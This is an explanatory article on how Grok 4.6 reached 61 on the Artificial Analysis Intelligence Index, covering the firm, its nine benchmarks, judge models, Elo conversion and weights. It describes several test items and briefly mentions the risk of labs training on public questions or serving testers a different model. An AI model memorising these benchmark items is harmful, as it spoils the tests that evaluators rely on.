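# Grok 4.6's score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, August 2026

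## What Artificial Analysis reported in August 2026

Grok 4.6 is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it on 12 August 2026. On the same day Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave it 61 out of 100 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several test results. This was five points higher than SpaceXAI's previous model, Grok 4.5, and equal to GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. Two Anthropic models scored higher.

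| Model | Lab | Effort setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | max | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | max, with fallback | 62 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | high | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | max | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | probably max | just behind Grok 4.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | high | 56 |

These are only the models in the announcement's comparison, not the whole ranking. An effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The announcement placed Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, just behind Grok 4.6 but gave neither its score nor its effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists two settings for the model, max and low, and the announcement almost certainly used max, given how high the model placed.

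"With fallback" means that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer when a message to Fable 5 trips its safeguards on subjects such as cybersecurity or biology. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw this happen in about 8% of the index's tasks when it first tested Fable 5 in June, so a small part of the score comes from Opus 4.8's answers. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) explains that the firm also ran Opus 5 with the fallback on, though the August announcement uses the label only for Fable 5.

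The setting for Grok 4.6 comes from SpaceXAI's release post, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). Its results table compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 but omits Opus 5, which ranked first. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) made the same comparison, with Grok 4.6 tied with Sol and one point behind Fable 5. Readers of the launch coverage could easily have thought Grok 4.6 was third best, or joint second.

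### The firm behind the index

Artificial Analysis is based in San Francisco. Micah Hill-Smith, now its chief executive, and George Cameron, its chief product officer, started it as a side project in 2023, while Hill-Smith was building a research assistant for lawyers. He recalled in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that he kept having to work out which model was good enough for each step, and that almost nobody was independently comparing models on quality, speed and price together. The site went public in January 2024. Two years later the firm employed just over 20 people.

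The founders decided early on to run the tests themselves instead of collecting the scores that labs publish. Labs prompt their models differently, which can change the ranking when rivals are only a few points apart. Hill-Smith gave the example of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google gave the model 32 worked examples for every topic to get a score above GPT-4's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

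Artificial Analysis runs a free website and earns its money from two groups of customers. Businesses that use AI buy reports, data and advice. The firm's *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a single seat at $417 a month, with negotiated prices for large organisations. Companies that build AI buy private benchmarking, in which the firm tests a product for its maker's own use, and can also buy help with a launch. In a brochure, Artificial Analysis (2025) offered labs performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation" for their launches, and on its enterprise services page it invites model labs to get in touch about the same kind of support.

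A company in the ranking may also be a customer of Artificial Analysis. The firm's stated policy is that providers cannot pay for results, changes to its method or a listing, and Cameron and Hill-Smith have publicly explained where they draw that line. Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. Neither company stated in its announcement whether SpaceXAI buys anything from the firm.

Artificial Analysis's backers include Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who accepted the firm into their startup programme, AI Grant, and funded its seed round. The other backers it lists are Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo, Clem Delangue, Guillermo Rauch, Charlie Songhurst and Shawn Wang. Two of these investors have ties to outlets that write about the firm. Wang, under the name swyx, conducted the Latent Space interview. Ng founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose article *Artificial Analysis Revamps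 Intelligence Index* discloses his stake.

Labs give the firm early access to models. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 and Opus 5 for Anthropic before their release, and its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) discloses that it did the same for OpenAI. The lab typically opens a private endpoint, an address at which only the tester can reach the model. Hill-Smith conceded in the Latent Space interview that the model at this address might not be the one the public gets. Under what it calls a mystery shopper policy, the firm registers accounts that do not carry its own domain name and repeats the tests on the public service, so that the lab cannot tell who is running them. He said no lab had objected, because each wants to know that its competitors cannot cheat either.

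It is less clear whether SpaceXAI gave Artificial Analysis early access to Grok 4.6. The August announcement has no line like the ones about Anthropic and OpenAI. But SpaceXAI's post of the same day includes the model's result on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of long office projects, and SiliconANGLE had reported that result by 9:27 p.m. Eastern time. When Grok 4.5 came out five weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis wrote that it would get to AA-Briefcase soon. This suggests that it did some testing of Grok 4.6 before release, but does not prove it, because the firm says it typically aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release.

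### SpaceXAI and Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI was called xAI until July 2026. Musk founded it as a separate AI company, and in 2025 it acquired X, the social network. In February 2026 he merged it with his rocket company, SpaceX (Condon and O'Brien, *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*, 2026). He said the reason was that power supplies on Earth could not meet the demand from AI, so data centres should move into orbit. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that Musk revealed the new name in May, SpaceX listed its shares in June, and the AI business publicly adopted the name on 6 July. The change was still incomplete in August, when the copyright line under the Grok 4.6 release post read "X.AI LLC".

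Grok is SpaceXAI's family of language models. The company presented version 4.6 as a development of Grok 4.5 "with a particular focus on long-running agents", which are systems that work on a task over many steps, and on interactive and visual work such as building an application from a short description. It found the model especially strong at turning a broad product idea into a working first version. It also noticed that on longer jobs the model had begun to check its work more often before moving on.

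The model accepts text and images and produces text. Its context window, the amount of material it can process in a single request, is 500,000 tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* equates to about 750 A4 pages. SpaceXAI has not disclosed the model's size, although Musk had disclosed Grok 4.5's, and has not released its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Grok 4.6 was available from the first day in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding tool, and in Cursor, a programming tool that the company had bought. Developers could also use it through SpaceXAI's programming interface and resellers such as OpenRouter, at the same listed price as Grok 4.5.

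### The terms used in testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. CritPt, for example, consists of 71 unpublished doctoral-level physics problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. When Artificial Analysis added CritPt to the index in version 4.0, the best model scored 11.6%.

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. GPT-5.6 Sol at its max setting wrote about 15,000 tokens, or some 11,000 words, for an average task in the index in July. Most of that is usually text the user doesn't need to read, because Sol, like Grok 4.6, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. For example, it would convert both times to the same time zone before answering whether a meeting at 3 p.m. in London clashes with one at 10 a.m. in New York. Each lab's models divide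 text in their own way, so the same page can come to a different number of tokens in two models. Artificial Analysis notes that prices generally refer to each model's own tokens.

The effort setting controls how long a model reasons. Grok 4.6 offers low, medium, high and xhigh. In the firm's measurements, it begins its answer after about 7 seconds at low and about 25 at xhigh. Claude Opus 5 also has a max setting, and on one test it writes roughly eight times as many tokens at max as at low. Each lab defines its own labels, so "high" at SpaceXAI and "max" at OpenAI do not stand for the same amount of reasoning, and a score reported without its setting is not very informative about the model.

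In an agentic task, a model works over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, files or a database. On AA-Briefcase, a model has to produce business documents such as spreadsheets, presentations and memos from a realistic set of project materials. Grok 4.6 averaged about 53 turns per task, where a turn is one round in which the model acts and gets a result back.

A model needs software called a harness to open files or run commands. The harness supplies the model's tools, runs its steps and sets its limits. Artificial Analysis wrote an open-source harness called Stirrup. The version the firm's founders described in January 2026 let a model search the web, execute code and work with files for up to 100 turns. Grok Build is also a harness. Because results depend on both the model and the harness, the firm's separate index of coding agents ranks pairs of the two, such as Grok 4.5 in Grok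 Build or GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex.

Artificial Analysis uses a model judge, a language model that grades or compares the work of the models under test, because work such as a slide deck has no answer key and human graders are slow and expensive. In version 4.0 of the index, for example, two models answered the same request from GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office work, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro declared a win, a loss or a tie. The firm turned many such verdicts into Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means the higher-rated model is more likely to win. Grok 4.6 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 25 points on the current edition of GDPval-AA, which on the usual Elo scale would mean winning about 54 comparisons in 100. A judge might favour models from its own maker, but the firm says it tested Gemini 3 Pro extensively and found no such bias.

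### The claim about the frontier

Artificial Analysis wrote that the result brought SpaceXAI "back to the intelligence frontier alongside OpenAI, behind only Anthropic". This is a strong claim to base on a single number. The "frontier" here means the group of models, or of labs, with the strongest results at a given date.

Grok 4.6's score of 61 combines ten separately weighted results from nine tests. It is based on version 4.1.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced six days earlier, on 6 August. A model's score depends partly on the edition. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on 9 June, 60 a week later on the new version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and 62 by August.

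Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61, but two models can reach the same average with different strengths. In SpaceXAI's own table, Sol is seven percentage points ahead on DeepSWE, a software engineering test outside the index, and Grok 4.6 is ahead on GDPval-AA. It is therefore unclear how much the tie means, and the Anthropic models' lead of one or two points may not mean much either.

The frontier has no agreed threshold. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) described six labs as being there, each with a model above 50 on the index. One was SpaceXAI, which Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) had already placed at the frontier on 8 July. The word "back" is therefore odd five weeks later, unless the threshold had moved in between.

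SpaceXAI has since released Grok 4.7, and Artificial Analysis gives Grok 4.6 a score of 31 on a later version of the index.

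## The nine tests in the index

Artificial Analysis wrote two of the nine tests in version 4.1.1, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience. The other seven come from companies and research groups, and Artificial Analysis runs them with its own settings. The first three tests below are agentic, and in the other six the model gets a question and writes an answer.

| Test | What the model has to do | Items | Grading | Public in August 2026 |
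|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce office documents | 220 tasks | Model judges compare two models' work | Tasks (there is no answer key) |
| 𝜏³-Banking | Serve a bank's customers | 97 tasks, five runs each | Final state of the bank's database | Tasks and grader |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do technical jobs in a terminal | 89 tasks, three runs each | Automatic checks, which must all pass | Tasks and checks |
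| SciCode | Write scientific code | 288 subproblems | Automatic tests of the code | Problems and tests |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions | 2,158 questions | Model judge with an answer key | Questions and answers |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice science questions | 198 questions | Match with the correct letter | Questions and answers |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 70 problems, five runs each | Grading server run by the test's authors | Problems only |
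| AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents | 100 questions | Model judge with an answer key | Questions and answers |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, or admit to not knowing | 6,000 questions | Model judge with an answer key | 600 of the questions |

The last column matters because a lab can train a model on public questions, by accident or on purpose. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the material in its index that labs cannot see. Apart from a test added to the index that month, the list contained only AA-Omniscience and the solutions to CritPt. Those two tests made up a little under a fifth of the index's weight in August.

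Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets some rules for all the tests. A model gets instructions but no worked examples. In most tests, only the first answer to a question counts (pass@1). If the firm runs a test several times, it averages all the attempts, so a model's result on 𝜏³-Banking is the share of 485 attempts that succeeded. When a request fails for technical reasons, the firm retries it up to 30 times before anyone looks into it.

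### GDPval-AA: office work

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to measure how well models do the kind of work people are paid for. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* describes how OpenAI built it. OpenAI picked nine industries that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, and 44 occupations within them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and Artificial Analysis uses those.

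Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* prints one task in full. The model acts as a touring band's sound technician and has to draw a stage plot, a one-page plan that shows each venue where the equipment goes. The two main singers hear themselves through earphones but also want their voices in the floor speakers in front of them. The drummer also sings, doesn't use earphones, and needs a speaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. The plan has to be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for all the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

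GDPval-AA has no answer key. Artificial Analysis has the model do the task and then compares its files with another model's. A grader could use a list to check parts of the stage plan, such as whether the drummer has a microphone, but two correct plans can look very different, and a stage crew might find one much easier to use.

The model works in Stirrup, the firm's own harness. It gets a sandbox, an isolated computer that already holds the task's files and a large collection of software. It can run commands there, search the web, read web pages and, if it accepts images, view pictures. It has up to 250 turns, compared with 100 in the first edition, and can submit its files at any point or give up and state a reason. When the context window is 70% full, the harness prompts the model to summarise its progress and deletes the earlier turns, and the model continues from the summary.

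For each comparison, Artificial Analysis takes two models' submissions for the same task and randomly labels them A and B. It then draws one judge from a panel of three language models. The judge sees the task, the reference files and both submissions, and picks the better submission or declares a tie. Because a single judge decides each comparison, any one judge's preferences affect only some of the verdicts.

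It is not certain which three models were the judges in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) called them only "frontier-model judges" when it introduced the panel in June. In September, the firm updated the panel "to current model versions", namely Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the August judges were probably older models from the same three labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They may have been Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, since the firm still uses those models to grade part of AA-Briefcase, but this is only a guess.

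### How comparisons become an Elo rating

A verdict tells the firm only which of two submissions a judge preferred. To get from thousands of verdicts to one number per model, it fits Elo ratings, a method best known from chess. The usual formula turns the gap between two ratings into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two sides. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger side a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%. The firm seems to use this standard scale. According to systems-analysis.ru, a lead of 121 points on an earlier GDPval-AA leaderboard implied a win rate of roughly 67%, which matches the formula.

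The firm fits the ratings by looking for the values that make the known comparison results most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Statisticians call this fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood.

Suppose human experts, model X and model Y are the only contestants, and each pair meets 100 times. Y beats the experts 75 times, and X beats Y 75 times. A 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 points, so if the experts are set at 1000, Y would get 1191 and X 1382. Those ratings predict that X beats the experts 90 times. If X actually beats them only 80 times, no set of ratings can match all three results exactly. The best fit puts Y at about 1149 and X at about 1298, which predicts 70 wins for X over Y and 85 over the experts. At the best fit, every contestant's predicted total of wins equals its real total, which for X is 155.

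The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them. The firm therefore has to choose a reference point, and in version 4.1 of the index it set the performance of human experts at 1000. On that scale, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Fable 5 at 1818 in June, Claude Opus 4.8 at 1638 and GPT-5.5 at 1531. The formula predicts that a judge would prefer Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8's about 74 times in 100, and to a human expert's about 99 times in 100.

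The second prediction, of 99 wins, deserves some caution because it probably rests mostly on the chain of ratings between a top model and human work. Direct comparisons between the two are probably rare. The firm first spreads a model's comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents, then concentrates on opponents with similar ratings, because a nearly certain result adds little information. (It improved its sampling in September, so the details may have been different in August.) An Elo rating also doesn't measure the share of tasks done correctly, since a stage plot with a missing microphone still wins if the other one is worse.

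### 𝜏³-Banking and Terminal-Bench: agents with a fixed standard

The other two agentic tests do have a definition of success, so a model's result does not depend on its opponents.

Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, developed 𝜏³-Banking (𝜏 is the Greek letter tau). The model being tested works on the support desk of a fictional bank, and a second model, GPT-5.4 Mini, plays the customer. The bank's rules cover 21 product categories in about 700 documents, totalling about 195,000 tokens. The model can search them by keyword or exact text. Neither method recognises synonyms, so a search for "stolen card" could miss a policy that only mentions "unauthorised use". Some of the tools the model needs are described only in these documents, so it has to read the right policy to learn that they exist.

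Suppose a customer reports a card payment she did not make. The model might have to find the rule on disputed payments, check that she qualifies, open a dispute and issue a provisional credit. The grader then checks the bank's database, and the attempt fails if no dispute is recorded there, even if the model's replies were polite and well informed. GPT-5.4 Mini also checks some conditions written in ordinary language. Each attempt can last up to 200 steps, including the customer's messages.

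Sierra's grader used to make errors when a conversation went off course and the model then recovered. Artificial Analysis switched to a corrected grader and updated tasks in version 4.1.1 of the index.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether a model can do technical work in a terminal, a window for typed commands. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed it with open-source programmers. Its 89 tasks cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. Tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, which the index used until June, range from "cobol-modernization" and "password-recovery" to "train-fasttext" and "install-windows-xp".

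Each task has its own set of automatic checks, and the model has to pass every one. A repaired program that passes nine checks out of ten scores zero. This is harsh, but a program that fails one check may well be useless to its owner. The score can also hide progress, because a model that improves from four checks out of ten to nine on every task gains no points.

Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench in a harness called Terminus 2, not in Stirrup. For each task, the model gets up to 250 rounds and usually two hours. In each round, it reviews the state of the terminal and plans its next commands. The firm found that these limits mainly stop models that are stuck in a loop. The older version allowed only 100 rounds and capped the number of tokens a model could read.

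### Code, science and long documents

SciCode also tests programming, but the model does not work as an agent. It writes Python functions for problems from 16 scientific disciplines. One example problem concerns the Haldane model, a theory of electrons on a honeycomb lattice. One function builds the matrix that describes the electrons' energy, a second uses this matrix to compute a quantity called the Chern number, and a third repeats the calculation over a grid of settings. For each step, the model gets the code from the earlier steps, a list of permitted software libraries and background notes by a scientist, and writes only the next function.

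Each step counts separately, so a model gets credit for the first two functions even if the third is wrong. The notes make the test easier by supplying the relevant physics, so the remaining work is mostly turning a formula into correct code. In August the grader stopped any program still running after 60 seconds and marked it as failed. The firm raised the limit to 300 seconds in September because some of those programs had been correct but slow.

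CritPt gives the model much less help, so the model has to work out the whole solution to each problem. The problems come from a wide range of subfields of physics. Artificial Analysis scores 70 of the 71, leaving out one that serves as an example. It runs each one five times, so a model's score is the share of 350 attempts that were correct.

The answer to a CritPt problem can be a number, a formula or a Python function. Artificial Analysis first asks the model to solve the problem, then asks it in a second request to put its answer into a fixed code format. A server run for the CritPt team checks the result. If the answer is a function, the server tests it on several inputs. The team approves access to the server case by case, which keeps the answers private even though anyone can download the problems. A model is also unlikely to guess a formula correctly.

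GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so a model that picks at random gets about 25%. "GPQA" stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", because the answers are hard to look up. Across the full set of 448 questions, experts with doctorates got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got only 34%, even with access to the web. The Diamond questions are those that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

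A model answering a GPQA question has to end with a line such as "Answer: C", and a short program picks out the letter. If there are several such lines, the program takes the last, so a model can revise its answer. By September the best models were scoring so high that Artificial Analysis called the test "saturated" and dropped it from the index.

Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam are not multiple-choice. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from experts in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 that need no image. One of the makers' sample questions asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in the tail of hummingbirds supports.

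The makers chose questions that several leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could not answer. This makes those models' scores artificially low, so the firm advises against comparing those scores with later models' scores. It should not affect comparisons between Grok 4.6 and its rivals, which all came out much later.

Since the answers are free text, a program cannot grade them by comparing letters, as it could with multiple choice. The firm gives the question, the model's response and the official answer to a judge model, which decides whether the two answers match. The firm instructs the judge to allow a small margin of error for numbers, and not to solve the problem itself or argue for another answer. This prevents the judge from replacing the experts' answer with its own mistake, but a model that answers correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong.

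AA-LCR, the firm's test of long-context reasoning, has 100 questions about company reports, government consultations, legal texts and other documents. Each question comes with about 100,000 tokens of text (about 150 A4 pages), and the model has to combine information from several places. For example, it might have to work out which of several companies had a certain fall in profits and then find another figure for that company. The test uses about 230 documents with three million tokens of distinct text, which suggests about 30 sets of documents with a few questions on each. In September, the firm corrected 16 answer keys and added grading instructions, so up to 16 of the 100 questions may have had a wrong or unclear key when Grok 4.6 took the test.

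The models that grade three of the tests had recently changed. Until 6 August, GPT-4o graded Humanity's Last Exam, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family graded AA-LCR, and one of Google's Gemini models graded AA-Omniscience. Version 4.1.1 of the index replaced all three with GPT-5.6 Luna, a model related to GPT-5.6 Sol, because its grades agreed well with those of human graders. Artificial Analysis reported that this change and the new version of 𝜏³-Banking moved most models' index scores by less than a point. But Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points with no change to the model.

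### AA-Omniscience: knowing and guessing

AA-Omniscience tests how many facts a model can recall and what it does when it can't recall one. The first edition, in use in August, had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. The model has no tools, so it cannot look anything up. The firm published 600 questions as a sample and kept the rest private.

The judge puts each response into one of four groups: correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. From these counts the firm calculates two figures, and each enters the index as a separate component:

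- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The non-hallucination rate is 1 minus the hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

The two figures have different denominators. Accuracy covers all 6,000 questions. The hallucination rate covers only those the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. Here are two invented models, with no partly correct answers to keep the sums simple:

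| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,300 | 1,500 |
| Incorrect | 2,400 | 900 |
| Not attempted | 300 | 3,600 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate | 2,400 / 2,700 = 89% | 900 / 4,500 = 20% |
| Non-hallucination rate | 11% | 80% |

The bold model has more than twice the knowledge of the cautious one, but when it doesn't have an answer, it nearly always makes one up. The cautious model usually reports that it doesn't have one. Someone who checks every answer might prefer the bold model, while a company that sends answers straight to its customers would have good reason to choose the cautious one.

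The firm also publishes a Net Score, which adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for incorrect ones and ignores questions the model declined. If each answer counts for one point, the bold model gets 900 out of 6,000, or 15%, and the cautious one gets 600, or 10%. The scores are fairly similar even though the models behave very differently. The index counts accuracy separately and gives it twice the weight of the other figure.

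Neither figure means much alone. A model that declined every question would have an accuracy of zero and a perfect non-hallucination rate. The non-hallucination rate can also fall when a model improves. If the cautious model learns the answers to 1,000 questions it used to decline, it has 2,500 correct answers and the same 900 incorrect ones. Its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 26%, because those 900 errors are now divided by the 3,500 questions it doesn't answer correctly, down from 4,500.

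## How the test results add up to 61

To calculate the index, Artificial Analysis puts each of the ten components on a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. It published the weights with version 4.1 in June. Its version history lists no change to them in version 4.1.1, so they also applied to Grok 4.6.

| Component | Weight | Improvement worth one index point |
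|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 100 Elo points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 6.3 percentage points |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 14% | 7.1 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 8.3 percentage points |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 8% | 12.5 percentage points |
| SciCode | 8% | 12.5 percentage points |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | 16.7 percentage points |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 16.7 percentage points |
| CritPt | 6% | 16.7 percentage points |
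| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination rate | 4% | 25 percentage points |

The three agentic tests at the top carry half the weight. A model can gain one index point by passing about six more of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks or by solving about 12 more of CritPt's 70 problems.

The firm's "Agents" category has a weight of only 34%, because the firm counts Terminal-Bench as coding, together with SciCode. In version 4.0, the four categories (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general) had 25% each. In its June announcement, the firm describes the new weights as a shift toward agentic workloads, but it doesn't explain how it chose the individual figures. The 16% weight for Terminal-Bench, for example, is a matter of judgement.

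### Turning an Elo rating into a percentage

Nine of the components are already percentages. GDPval-AA produces an Elo rating, which the firm converts with a simple rule:

share = (Elo − 500) / 2000

A rating below 500 counts as 0%, and one above 2500 counts as 100%. Grok 4.6 had a rating of 1753, which converts to (1753 − 500) / 2000, or 62.65%. The test has a weight of 20%, so it contributes 12.53 points to the index.

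Artificial Analysis's current methodology gives this rule only for AA-Briefcase, because GDPval-AA is no longer part of the index. But systems-analysis.ru, citing the July methodology, gives the same rule for GDPval-AA v2. Version 4.1.1 changed other tests, so the rule almost certainly still applied on 12 August.

On this scale, a human expert's rating of 1000 converts to 25%. A model would need a rating of 2500 to score 100%, and at that rating it would lose to a human expert only about twice in 10,000 comparisons. So an index score of 61 does not mean the model got 61% of the work right.

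The firm could have used the predicted chance of beating a human expert instead. That would be easier to interpret, but it would hardly separate the best models. Grok 4.5, rated 1526, would get 95.4% and Grok 4.6 would get 98.7%. The gap between the two models would account for 0.7 index points, compared with 2.3 under the actual rule.

How much GDPval-AA affects the ranking depends on the firm's choice of range, 500 to 2500, as well as its choice of weight. If the firm had used 1000 to 2000 and kept the weight at 20%, the gap between the two Groks would have been worth 4.5 index points.

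A model's rating changes as the firm adds new models and comparisons, but the index uses the rating from when the firm added the model. VentureBeat reported the same practice for version 4.0 in January. This practice keeps a model's index score from drifting, but it also means the index can combine ratings from different months.

Claude Fable 5 was rated 1818 in June and 1741 in SpaceXAI's August table, 12 points below Grok 4.6. If the index was still using the June figure, Fable 5 got 0.65 index points more than Grok 4.6 on a test where it was by then slightly behind. That matters because the two models are only one point apart overall. Artificial Analysis updated the frozen ratings once, during version 4.0, and may have done so again.

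### Rebuilding the score

Grok 4.6's results on the three agentic tests come from the text of Artificial Analysis's launch announcement. The other seven results below come from the firm's current page for the model.

| Component | Result | Index points | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1753 (62.65%) | 12.53 | Launch |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.4% | 14.14 | Launch |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 50.7% | 7.10 | Launch |
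| Humanity's Last Exam | 44.1% | 5.29 | Later page |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 46.2% | 3.70 | Later page |
| SciCode | 53.0% | 4.24 | Later page |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | 5.61 | Later page |
| AA-LCR | 81.0% | 4.86 | Later page |
| CritPt | 19.7% | 1.18 | Later page |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination rate | 60.3% | 2.41 | Later page |
| **Total** | | **61.06** | |

The total matches the published score, but some of the rows are probably slightly wrong. The later page gives results for the xhigh effort setting, whereas the score of 61 was for the high setting. The results for SciCode, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience also come from later editions of those tests. The new AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and omits many that had become too easy, which should lower a model's accuracy.

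The errors must largely cancel out, though, so the sum is more trustworthy than any single row. The three launch results contribute 33.77 points. For the total to round to 61, the other seven components must have contributed between 26.73 and 27.73, and the later figures for those seven add up to 27.29.

The change in the 𝜏³-Banking score is harder to explain. The later page gives 43.3%, down from 50.7% at launch, although the firm lists no newer edition of the test. With the lower figure, the total would be 60.0. The different effort setting may be responsible, but it would be a little odd for more reasoning to lower the score.

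### Where the five points came from

Grok 4.6's five-point gain is measured from Grok 4.5's score of 56 on version 4.1.1 of the index. Grok 4.5 had scored 54 when Artificial Analysis first tested it in July. Much of that rise probably came from corrections to the tasks and grader in 𝜏³-Banking, where Grok 4.5 scored 33% in July and its current page lists 42.1%. That difference adds 1.3 points to the index score.

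Most of the Grok 4.5 results below come from Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5*. The Elo rating is from SpaceXAI's launch table, and the two AA-Omniscience figures are from July.

| Component | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1526 | 1753 | +2.27 |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 42.1% | 50.7% | +1.20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.6% | 88.4% | +1.09 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination rate | 46% | 60.3% | +0.57 |
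| CritPt | 15.4% | 19.7% | +0.26 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7% | 44.1% | +0.17 |
| AA-LCR | 79.3% | 81.0% | +0.10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.1% | 93.5% | +0.02 |
| SciCode | 55.0% | 53.0% | −0.16 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 52% | 46.2% | −0.46 |
| **Total** | **56.00** | **61.06** | **+5.06** |

The Grok 4.5 results add up to 56.0, which also matches the published score and is further evidence for the Elo rule. If the index had used the chance of beating a human expert instead, Grok 4.6 would have scored about 68 and Grok 4.5 about 65.

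About nine tenths of the gain came from the three agentic tests, with almost half from GDPval-AA alone. The other six tests together added only half a point. This fits SpaceXAI's statement that it trained the model partly by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on agentic tasks in office work, coding and specialised fields such as computer-aided design.

The two AA-Omniscience rows are weak evidence about the models, because they compare results from different editions of the test. Grok 4.6 may know at least as many facts as Grok 4.5 and just have faced harder questions. The two rows nearly cancel out, so they hardly affect the total. The drop in SciCode is more likely to be real, since both results appear to use the newer grading, but it is only about six of the test's 288 subproblems.

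GDPval-AA's contribution depends on which rating for Grok 4.5 the index used. Grok 4.5's July rating was 1543, and if the firm had kept that figure, the gain from this test would be 2.1 points instead of 2.3. The figure for 𝜏³-Banking is less certain. With the 43.3% from Grok 4.6's later page, the gain from this test would be 0.2 points instead of 1.2, and the model's total gain would be about four points.

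GPQA Diamond adds 5.6 points to each model's score, more than four times what CritPt adds to Grok 4.6's. But the two Groks do almost equally well on it, so it hardly affects the comparison between them.

### The score with other weights

The same results give different totals if the weights change. In the table below, the row for one quarter shows the total when the agentic tests count for 25% instead of 50% and the tests within each group keep their relative weights. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, uses a similar method to calculate separate scores for coding, science and other categories in the current index.

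| Weighting | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official weights | 56.0 | 61.1 | 5.1 |
| Ten components, equal weights | 55.9 | 60.0 | 4.1 |
| Agentic tests at one quarter | 54.8 | 57.8 | 3.0 |
| Agentic tests only | 58.4 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| The other six tests only | 53.6 | 54.6 | 1.0 |

The fall from 61.1 to 57.8 doesn't matter much, since other models' scores would change too. The change in the gain over Grok 4.5 is more interesting. Someone who mainly wants an agent would see a gain of nine points, while someone who asks questions and reads the answers would see roughly one.

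The effect of equal weighting depends on whether one counts components or tests. AA-Omniscience supplies two of the ten components, so it gets 20% of the weight when components count equally. If the nine tests count equally instead, and AA-Omniscience's two components keep their two-to-one split, Grok 4.6 scores 60.4 and its gain shrinks to 3.7 points.

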